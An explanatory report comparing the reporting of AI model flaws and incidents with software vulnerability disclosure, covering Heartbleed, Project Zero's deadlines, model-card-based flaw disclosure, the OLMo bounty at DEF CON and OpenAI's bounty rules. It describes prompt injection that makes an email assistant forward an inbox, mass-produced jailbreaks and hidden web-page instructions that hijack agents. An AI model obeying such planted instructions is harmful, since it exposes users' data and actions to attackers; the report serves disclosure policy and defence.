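# Reporting flaws and safety incidents in AI systems, compared with software vulnerability disclosure

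## How software vulnerability disclosure works

People outside an AI company regularly find flaws in its models, such as an input that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, or a medical assistant's tendency to give worse advice about women than about men. Flaw reporting means telling the developer about such a problem, and sometimes telling others, so that someone can fix it. In incident reporting, a developer tells the people affected, a regulator or the public that its model has already caused harm or has operated outside the limits its operator set. Both practices are new, and much of their vocabulary and procedure comes from software security, where researchers and companies have spent more than thirty years working out how to handle flaws that outsiders find in a company's product.

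### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest of the terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting problems with AI systems, uses the term for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A problem can count as a flaw even if nobody has attacked the system and no harm has occurred yet.

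A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to break its security policy. The CVE programme, which keeps the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, counts a weakness as a vulnerability only if exploiting it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024).

An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A near-miss is an event that did not cause any of these but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Safety engineers use "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" the same way and separate the two terms only by the profession that uses them, so readers comparing papers need to check which meaning each one uses.

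If an AI assistant reads and sends a company's email, its ability to send mail without asking anyone is a hazard. If a stranger can make the assistant forward the whole inbox by hiding an instruction in a message, the assistant has a vulnerability. When someone does this and customers' messages leak, the company has an incident; if an employee notices and cuts the connection in time, it has a near-miss. If the assistant promises customers refunds that the company does not offer, that is also a flaw, even though no attacker is involved and no security policy covers it.

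### Full disclosure and private reporting

Whoever finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, often with working attack code. Researchers in the 1990s did this on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993. They argued that users learn they are exposed and can switch the product off, that the vendor (the product's maker) can no longer pretend nothing is wrong, and that criminals may already know about the flaw.

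The argument for telling only the vendor is that announcing a flaw before a remedy exists can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988, gives this warning in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. Vendors also have self-interested reasons to prefer silence, including the wish to avoid bad press, which CERT/CC lists in *Disclosure Choices*. The same page describes a compromise called limited disclosure, in which the finder publishes enough for users to protect themselves but withholds the attack code and other technical detail.

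Purely private reporting gave vendors little reason to hurry. Google's security researchers reported flaws privately and let the vendor choose the publication date for over a decade before the company set up Project Zero, its team for finding vulnerabilities in widely used products from Google and other companies. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took more than six months and that some never came. This is one party's recollection, not a count, but it explains why the team later insisted on setting the publication date itself.

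Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the compromise that grew out of this dispute. The finder tells the vendor first and holds off publishing for a limited time so the vendor can prepare a fix, and the vendor accepts that publication will follow. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal wrote down a version of the process in 2002, and the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council produced another in 2004. People in the industry long called the practice "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Microsoft proposed "coordinated" in 2010, according to TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?*, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since adopted the term. Some disclosure practices are now required by law. Cattell and colleagues list duties for US civilian agencies and, under the EU's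 Cyber Resilience Act, for software manufacturers.

The parties to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) never agreed on who decides when a vulnerability is made public. Project Zero describes CVD as a system in which the vendor always sets the date. CERT/CC describes a looser negotiation, in which everyone who knows about the vulnerability keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CERT/CC also concedes that no formula minimises the harm in every case.

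### The Heartbleed bug, step by step

The disclosure of Heartbleed, a bug in the free encryption library OpenSSL, followed the usual sequence. A large part of the web relied on OpenSSL when the bug was disclosed in 2014, and Mark Cox of the OpenSSL project published much of the chronology, with dates, the same month.

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, had found a mistake in OpenSSL's "heartbeat" feature by 21 March 2014. One computer sends another a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection is still open. OpenSSL never checked the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive that much of the adjacent data in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The mistake had been in released versions for two years.

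**Private report.** Google told the OpenSSL team about the flaw on 1 April. This step often goes less smoothly. A finder may struggle to learn whom to contact, and many vendors have never received a vulnerability report. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) compares the reaction of novice vendors to the stages of grief, beginning with denial. Large vendors keep a product security incident response team (PSIRT) to receive and handle reports. A finder who gets no answer, or whose discovery affects many vendors at once, can go to a coordination centre instead.

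**Acknowledgement and validation.** The recipient confirms that the report has arrived, tries to reproduce the problem and decides how urgent it is. Security teams call this initial assessment triage. Many reports fail at this stage because they describe the problem too vaguely or repeat something the vendor already knows. Heartbleed was easy to confirm because anyone could send the malformed message and inspect the reply.

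Google's engineers had written a patch and sent it with their report. Its few lines of code made OpenSSL discard any heartbeat whose stated length exceeded its actual length. Vendors cannot always write a patch so quickly, and may offer a workaround in the meantime. OpenSSL's users could also rebuild the software with heartbeats switched off.

Under an embargo, people who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret until the patch is released. OpenSSL planned to publish its patch for the Heartbleed bug on 9 April 2014. Google had told some infrastructure companies under embargo, so a few large services were protected before the bug was public. In the first days of April, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the same bug and reported it to Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. Two teams had now found the bug within weeks of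 each other, and a third might soon do the same, so OpenSSL released the patch that day.

OpenSSL published its advisory on 7 April. In a few sentences, it named the affected versions, described the missing check, credited Mehta and told users to install version 1.0.1g.

A released patch has no effect until someone installs it. Robert Graham, a security researcher who scanned the internet for exposed servers, counted about 600,000 just after publication and still about 300,000 two months later. Project Zero calls this delay the patch gap. Willis (2025), announcing a change in Project Zero's practice, described an earlier gap, when a component's maker has a fix but the companies that use the component in phones and other products have not yet adopted it. A fix for a bug in a chip's driver may pass through two or three firms before it reaches a phone's owner.

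### Catalogues, scores, standards and bounties

Several institutions make these steps routine. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which dates from 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability one number so that vendors, newspapers and network administrators can be sure they mean the same bug. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160. Because it was discovered twice, it briefly had a second number, which was later withdrawn as a duplicate. Organisations designated as CVE numbering authorities issue the numbers within their own fields, and MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the system, settles disputes.

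Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the kinds of mistake that cause the individual vulnerabilities CVE identifies. Heartbleed belongs under CWE-125, "out-of-bounds read", together with thousands of unrelated bugs in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should be using. Grouping bugs by cause helps engineers who want to stop making the same error.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, whether the attack needs a password or a victim's click, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability are lost. A formula then converts the answers into a score. Heartbleed scored 5.0 under version 2, which treated the leak as a partial loss of confidentiality, and 7.5 under version 3. A score therefore means little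 unless the reader knows which version produced it. The current version, 4.0, was published in 2023.

Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147:2018 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers the work inside the company between those steps, which includes investigating the report, ranking it and developing the remedy. CERT/CC adapted its own account of the phases of disclosure from ISO/IEC 30111.

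In a bug bounty programme, a vendor pays outsiders for valid reports within a scope it announces beforehand. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programmes for vendors that prefer not to run their own. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative instead buys vulnerabilities from researchers itself and passes them to the responsible vendor, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

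Bug bounty programs have recently had to handle reports of flaws that AI tools find and write up. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company receives fifteen times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. Google has also decided to automatically publish every report submitted from 1 December 2026 that earns $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. A company can easily use bounties to buy researchers' silence, and automatic publication reduces that temptation.

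### The 90-day deadline

Project Zero responded to slow vendors by setting a publication date that the vendor does not control. It gave vendors 90 days from the report, or seven if attackers were already using the vulnerability. From February 2015, it allowed up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready. In 2020, it tried publishing on day 90 even if the vendor had released a fix sooner. Willis (2021) then introduced the "90+30" rule. If a vendor met the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch to publish the technical details, so that users had time to install it. For example, the details of a bug patched on day 47 became public on day 77.

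Vendors mostly met the 90-day deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under it and published 95 of them without a patch, which it reports as 95.5% fixed in time. It extended the deadline in only ten cases, one of which covered the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown and took 216 days. Project Zero's own figures show that vendors can meet such a deadline, but not how many would have fixed flaws as quickly without one, though it does mention one vendor whose response became 40% faster over seven years. This report discusses studies that try to isolate the effect of deadlines with the evidence on harm.

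One objection to publishing an unfixed vulnerability is that it helps criminals. Project Zero long replied that its reports usually describe only one of the bugs needed for an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a bug of their own. This reply assumed that few people have the skill to turn a report into an attack, an assumption Project Zero had dropped by late 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) argues that language models now let attackers find the same bugs as defenders and use a patch to work out, almost at once, the flaw it fixes. The 30 days for installing patches therefore gave users a false sense that the flaws were still secret.

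Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed, and no longer allows a grace period. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The remaining exceptions cover vulnerabilities under active attack, details that others have already made public, and vendors who ask for publication. Project Zero may also, rarely, grant an extension for cases like Spectre. It made the change partly because of its workload. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer argue with each vendor over whether a bug counts as fixed.

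The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* relays three cases from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, that suggest secrecy has become short-lived. In one, he reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another, he used a language model to build a working attack from a published patch in half an hour. The third is the Linux vulnerability Dirty Frag. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed on a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions in the spring of 2026, but third parties who had found the same class of bug broke it within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. Because one practitioner picked these three cases to make a point, they do not show how often such failures happen, but they do show that each part of the old timetable can fail. Project Zero's claim about the volume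 of its own findings also supports this.

Vendors consulted by Project Zero raised some good objections. They said that an abrupt change would expose users while vendors were still speeding up, that vendors would fix bugs with deadlines before worse bugs without them, and that a vendor that knew it could not meet the date might stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some value in the short term, which is why the reduction comes in stages. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up.

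The software industry has no single disclosure deadline. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious vulnerabilities that it finds in other people's software and 45 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero does not vary its deadline by severity, arguing that severity does not change how likely an attacker is to find the bug. The Zero Day Initiative's general limit was 120 days when it revised its rules in 2022, with shorter limits for bugs that a vendor had already failed to patch properly. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the company's timelines open-ended by default. All these rules cover bugs that an organization reports to others, so they do not bind an AI company when an outsider reports a flaw in one of its own models.

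Since July 2025, Project Zero has also made its deadlines public. Within about a week of sending a report, it publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline, but no technical detail. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* page lists a report about macOS sent to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. This lets companies that build on someone else's component know that a fix should be on its way.

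### Breach notification

Heartbleed also led to an incident at the Canada Revenue Agency, which announced on 14 April 2014 that someone had used the bug to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from its systems. The agency told those taxpayers by registered letter what had happened, so that they could watch for fraud. By contrast, OpenSSL had published an advisory a week earlier to tell all users of its software about the weakness and how to remove it.

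Software security handles reports of flaws separately from reports of incidents. In vulnerability disclosure, an outsider tells a product's maker about a weakness, at first in confidence and mostly by custom. In breach notification, an organisation that has suffered an incident tells the authorities and the victims, usually because the law requires it. California's breach law took effect in 2003, and other American states followed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation must also tell the individuals affected if the risk to them is high. A software vendor may never have to send such a notice about a bug in its product, because the breach happens on a customer's machines. An AI developer that runs its own model can have both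 roles, receiving reports of flaws from outsiders and being responsible for telling outsiders what the model has done.

### The assumptions behind coordinated disclosure

The sequence from private report to installed patch depends on five conditions. Heartbleed comfortably met all but the last.

1. There is a definite defect. OpenSSL either checked the length of the message or it did not, and nobody could reasonably call the missing check a matter of taste.
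2. The finder can demonstrate the defect, and the demonstration works again when the vendor tries it.
3. An identifiable vendor owns the product and can change it. CERT/CC regards the vendor as the party best placed, in most cases, to correct a vulnerability at its origin.
4. A patch removes the defect. A server running version 1.0.1g does not answer the malformed heartbeat, however the attacker words it.
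5. Secrecy protects users until the patch reaches them, because few people know of the hole and others are unlikely to find it in the meantime. With Heartbleed somebody else did find it: Codenomicon came upon the bug independently, and OpenSSL published two days earlier than it had planned.

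## Deciding whether a model's behaviour is a reportable flaw

Coordinated disclosure assumes a definite defect that the finder can reproduce. Much of an AI product is ordinary software, which meets that assumption. Chatbots run on web servers, databases and machine-learning libraries, which have the same bugs as other programs. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) give the example of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The bug has a CVE number like any other, and they see no difficulty in handling such cases the usual way.

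Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, is harder to classify. Cattell and colleagues argue that whether it is a vulnerability depends on the product. A chatbot that can only talk may have nothing to protect, while an assistant with access to someone's email or calendar needs defences. When they wrote in 2024, Microsoft's AI bounty excluded prompt injection unless it exposed another user's privileged information. This exception is still a security criterion, since it depends on whether an attacker gains access that the operator meant to deny.

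Many complaints about models involve no such access. For example, a chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, invent a court case or write warmer references for men than for women. The developer then has to decide whether the complaint is about a flaw, an expected error or a difference of opinion.

### Why model behaviour is harder to judge

People expect a model to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter let one bad email through is of little use, and the developer may simply add the email to the training data. Cattell and colleagues, who use this example, think that even thousands of missed emails might not justify a change to the code. A report of a way to get any email past the filter is much more useful, because the developer may have to change how the filter works. They also point out that some failures are unacceptable even once, while others matter only in enormous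 numbers.

Reproducing a failure can be difficult too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Developers also update the models on their servers without telling users, so a finder's example may stop working before the company has tried it.

Developers often have not written down what they want a model to do. It was clear without a written policy that OpenSSL should not send passwords to strangers, but reasonable people disagree about when a chatbot should refuse a question about drugs. Complaints about bias are also hard to judge, because someone can make a fair model look biased by collecting only its bad answers, and an outsider who cannot see the model's overall results may have no way to tell. The developer can also reject a sound complaint on statistical grounds that nobody else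 can check.

Harm may also occur without an attacker. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) cite two cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, in which lawyers reportedly gave courts false case law that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had made up. The lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such cases are the unfortunate but expected result of a known error rate or evidence of a deeper problem. A security team that looks only for what an attacker could gain would not ask that question.

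### CERT/CC's experience with machine learning

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw differs mainly in covering more than security, so the two definitions are closer than people arguing about them suggest.

The CVE programme's rules also allowed more issues to count as vulnerabilities than its own definition did. Under the 2020 rules, an issue had to be treated as a vulnerability if the product's owner called it one. A numbering authority was supposed to accept an issue that broke the product's security policy, and could accept one with some other negative impact. Spring and colleagues, who work at CERT/CC and its parent institute, considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws were given CVE numbers and concluded that the rules would not need rewriting.

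They expected the difficulties to come later, because a CVE number usually identifies a mistake in a particular product that its maker can correct. Many weaknesses in machine learning come from the method itself, so every model built with it inherits them. Security teams have had little recent practice with such weaknesses. The last comparable case was probably in 2008, when researchers demonstrated practical attacks on MD5, an algorithm that many programs used to check that data had not changed. A trained model is easier to fit into the CVE catalogue, since it is fairly clearly a product.

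Whether a flaw gets a CVE number affects what people do about it. When regulations require US civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which only includes flaws with CVE numbers. An agency can therefore comply fully and still ignore a flaw that doesn't have one.

Cattell and colleagues describe two early cases with different outcomes. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's antivirus model. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE number. A flaw in Proofpoint's email filter did receive one, although the attacker first had to collect many emails with their scores and use them to build a copy of the model. Two cases are not enough to show a pattern, but a researcher in 2019 could not have predicted these outcomes from the definition.

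In the summer of 2023, CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon University saw a need for a separate AI response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. That team and CERT/CC now examine each report sent through FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it warranted, according to the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. CERT/CC can therefore receive reports of flaws that are not obviously vulnerabilities, but its staff decide case by case which ones to pursue.

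### One process for every flaw

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, want developers to extend disclosure programmes to flaws of all kinds. Their strongest argument is that flaws unrelated to security also hurt people. Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, mentions bad mental health advice and sexual images made without the subject's consent. A programme that accepts only security reports will miss much of this harm, even if it works perfectly.

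Longpre and Appel also argue that unclear rules discourage reporting. Researchers who cannot tell what counts as a flaw may say nothing, or may tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Software security already has standard reports, bounties, coordination centres and legal protection for people who find flaws, and adapting these should be quicker than inventing new ones. To account for random errors, Longpre and Appel recommend that anyone reporting a bad output also state how often it appears in response to relevant prompts.

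NIST, the US standards agency, received similar advice while drafting its AI risk framework. Lawfare's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* relays the view of Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci that policymakers should treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks unless someone proves otherwise. By contrast, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stressed in 2022 that machine-learning vulnerabilities often differ fundamentally from those in other software. The two views are compatible if developers keep the reporting process but change the test for accepting a report.

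FLARE-AI applies the broad scope by accepting every flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident. It then asks whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. A nurse who notices dangerous advice can report it without deciding whether it is a vulnerability or a hazard. The main drawback is that the recipient has to sort the reports. A developer that considers every report still needs some standard for rejecting them, and the FLARE-AI paper acknowledges that defining a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour that others may dispute.

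### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose using the developer's own documentation as that standard. Their framework, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, which is a narrower definition than FLARE-AI's. The developer would publish the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document describing the model and its uses.

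The intent section gives the purpose of the system and, where possible, figures for how well it should work. Examples include an image generator whose pictures are supposed to be safe for children and free of demographic bias, and a malware detector with a stated false-positive rate of 0.001. The scope section sets limits and lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. The card should describe the whole product, including any filters, because a filter may block hate speech that the model would produce on its own.

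A report would then go through four steps:

1. The reporter submits one or more inputs with the resulting outputs, and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that the examples really show the reported behaviour.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
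4. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the developer before it rules.

Accepted flaws would enter a public catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), modelled on CVE. The system would keep the examples and test later versions of the model against them, since a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

The panel is the most important part of the proposal. In software disclosure, if a vendor rejects a report, the finder can publish a demonstration and let others judge. When the complaint is about bias, the developer may be the only party with enough data to settle it. A panel could examine that data without making it public, and could reject misleading claims from either the finder or the developer.

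The main weakness is that the developer writes the standard by which others will judge its model. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's detailed model card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for a Mistral model that other companies were meant to adapt. The same answer could count as a flaw in Llama 2 but not in Mistral's model, so a developer can reduce its number of flaws by promising less. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause that would bring any sufficiently widespread use into scope, even if the developer did not plan for it. They do not specify how widespread the use must be, and they acknowledge that model cards have no agreed standard.

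### Separate channels for security and content

Several developers limit their security programmes to security flaws and handle complaints about content elsewhere. In their FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends content violations to other channels. OpenAI takes vulnerability reports through the bounty firm Bugcrowd and has a separate form for reporting content.

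There is a good case for this division. Security staff know how to work out what an attacker can reach and how urgently to fix the flaw. They have no special expertise in judging whether a chatbot's account of a religious dispute is offensive or its advice on diabetes is sound. A developer may learn very little from a single bad answer, but a team that collects thousands of complaints can see which kinds of failure are becoming common. Putting both kinds of report in one queue could also delay the response to a serious vulnerability, and security teams already receive far more reports than they used to.

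The division only works if someone acts on the content complaints. According to the FLARE-AI survey, OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme provides for public disclosure and coordination with other organisations, but OpenAI's content form provides for neither. Someone who reports a bad answer may therefore have fewer ways to make the problem public than someone who reports a website bug.

Many vendors do not explain which AI issues can be reported. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classes 16% of vendors as "proactive", meaning that they specify which AI issues are in scope. Another 44% do not discuss AI, and 39% either dismiss AI-related reports or have no disclosure mechanism. Acceptance was low for jailbreaks (27%), harmful outputs (45%) and hallucinations (17%). These percentages presumably cover only the vendors whose policies address AI. Jailbreaks are hard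 to classify as either security or content issues because they need an attacker but often produce only text.

A developer could combine the three approaches by receiving all reports at one address, sending whatever an attacker can exploit to the security team, and judging the rest against its model card. The disagreement over who should have the final say when the developer rejects a report is harder to resolve. Only Cattell and colleagues offer a full answer, and they had not tested it when they published.

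### The OLMo bounty at DEF CON

AI Village, a group of hackers and researchers interested in machine learning, hosted a test of the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, running with a separate filter called WildGuard. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure* had left out the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody had tried it, as one of its authors admitted before the event in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*.

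The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims. It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and WildGuard as a barrier to harmful ones. Participants had to show that the system fell short of the card. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money.

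The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. It wanted evidence of a systematic failure, but many hackers, used to proving a vulnerability with a single working example, submitted one prompt that had produced a harmful answer. A security engineer was frustrated when the panel refused his single prompts, so during the first day it began paying $50 for an interesting example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants soon found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The engineer was annoyed again, but he went on to build broader demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total.

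A policy researcher instead read the card closely. Its claim to support all common uses implied that OLMo could give legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily did so, sometimes with invented material, and the panel changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this substantially reduces the likelihood that responsible users will repeat the harm in the two court cases, but they did not measure that effect. The edit did not make OLMo less likely to give legal advice, nor did it protect users who never read the card. If a developer can resolve a flaw by narrowing the card's claims, the standard for judging flaws needs something like the common-use clause.

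The panel also discovered that the system it had been judging was not set up as expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse but did not insert a refusal itself. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see this, and many of their reports were partly about how the two components were connected. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot have the same problem because they seldom know which component failed.

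Other problems were more practical. The organisers had three months to prepare and joined four pieces of software. None of them let participants label each answer as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scoring confused more than it helped. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. Judging some answers required knowledge of law or chemistry, and whether others were harmful depended on the user's intentions or on local customs. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. This is sensible for medical diagnosis but harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

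The event showed that outsiders can quickly learn to write evidence-based flaw reports with help. It did not test the appeals panel, because the judges belonged to OLMo's own safety programme, with volunteers to speak up for participants. Two of the three people who wrote Coordinated Flaw Disclosure also helped write the account of the event, so the account is not an independent evaluation, though it openly describes what went wrong.

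### Testing a claimed failure rate

If a developer publishes a failure rate, an outsider can test it. Suppose a company states in its system card, the document it publishes with a model, that its assistant gives unsafe answers to at most 1% of ordinary questions about medicines. A pharmacist asks 400 representative questions and finds 12 unsafe answers, a rate of 3%. She needs to know whether chance could explain the difference.

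A confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with her result. The Wilson interval suits small percentages. For k failures in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 12 failures in 400 trials, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The whole range lies above 1%, so the result contradicts the company's claim. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the pharmacist would expect four failures, and fewer than one in a thousand such tests would produce 12 or more.

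Had she found only one failure, the interval would run from about 0.04% to 1.4%. This does not contradict the claim, because a model that met the 1% limit could easily produce the result. It does not quite confirm the claim either, since the true rate might still be slightly above 1%. (The simpler formula in many textbooks gives a lower limit below zero here, which is impossible for a failure rate.)

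The calculation assumes that both sides agree on what counts as unsafe. If the company persuades a neutral expert that five of the 12 answers were acceptable, seven failures remain, the lower end of the interval drops to about 0.9%, and the contradiction disappears without another test. The panel at DEF CON therefore needed people who understood law and chemistry as well as statistics.

The questions also have to represent the use that the company's claim covers. If the pharmacist asked 1,200 questions and left out 800 that produced safe answers, the true failure rate was 12 in 1,200, or 1%. The DEF CON organisers recorded every prompt and answer so that participants could not hide the model's successes. A company receiving a report from outside has no such record unless the tests ran through an account it can inspect.

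Chance is more likely to produce a false report when many people test the same claim. Eight failures in 400 are just enough to put the whole interval above 1%. If 200 people each ran the test on a model with a true failure rate of 1%, about ten of them would see eight or more failures by chance. The company should therefore repeat a borderline test with new questions before it accepts or rejects the report. Twelve failures would be harder to attribute to chance.

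### When a single failure is enough

A failure rate measured on ordinary questions describes the risk to ordinary users, but not the risk from an attacker, who can choose a question that works and use it repeatedly.

Suppose the single failure the pharmacist found came from a question containing an odd phrase. She sends the same question 20 more times and gets the unsafe answer 18 times. The Wilson interval for that prompt's failure rate is roughly 70% to 97%. The company's claim about ordinary questions may still be true, but anyone who knows the phrase can get the unsafe answer on most tries. If the phrase also works in other questions, it is much like the recipe for beating a spam filter.

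Even an unreliable attack may be good enough if the attacker wants a password or a usable step towards a weapon, because one successful answer may be all they need. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A program can make that many attempts quickly unless the developer limits or detects repeated requests.

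The DEF CON panel had good reason to stop paying for single jailbreaks, since participants were producing endless examples of a known type of failure. McGregor and colleagues still recognise such examples as analogous to vulnerabilities. A developer that applied the panel's rule to every report could reject a new and reliable attack because it came without a representative sample. The software norm carries over fairly well to flaws that an attacker can repeat. The finder needs to provide the prompt, the model version and the number of attempts that succeeded, and the developer can then test the attack.

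## Submitting and receiving a flaw report

A finder who has documented a repeatable failure, with the prompt, the model version and the number of attempts, has to decide where to report it. The large developers each run several channels, with different rules on payment and publication. Coordination centres and public databases also take reports about any company's models. The choice of channel can determine whether the finder is paid, whether they are free to publish, and how much legal protection they have.

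### Reporting to OpenAI

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of model answers. According to TechTarget, OpenAI said on the programme's page that safety issues do not suit a bounty because they are not discrete bugs. In August 2024, when Anthropic began testing a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, no technology company had one in place, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

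OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, alongside its older security programme. It accepts flaws that could cause real harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. Most of the scope concerns agents, which are AI systems that browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. For example, a finder can report text that hijacks someone else's agent, or an agent that takes a materially harmful action. The programme also covers leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning and ways to evade an account ban. The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme can still reach the right team. The announcement gives no reward amounts and no rule on publication.

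Under OpenAI's rules, a hijacking attack has to work at least half the time to qualify, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts the finder should make. A small sample leaves the true success rate uncertain. If an attack works in 12 of 20 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 39% to 78%. The finder would need 15 successes in 20 for the whole interval to lie above 50%. With this threshold, OpenAI's staff can avoid chasing failures they cannot reproduce, but they may also exclude dangerous attacks. If 10,000 agents visited a web page with a hidden instruction that worked only 10% of the time, it would hijack about 1,000 of them.

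The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's example is one that makes the model use rude language or repeat something easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

OpenAI pays for some biology jailbreaks through a private programme. In August 2026 it was offering $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many questions. In the previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants had to find one prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

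Someone who notices bad medical advice from an OpenAI model has to report it through the company's content or feedback forms, and is not paid for the report. OpenAI is also unlikely to assign a CVE number to a model flaw, because its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses.

### Reporting to Anthropic

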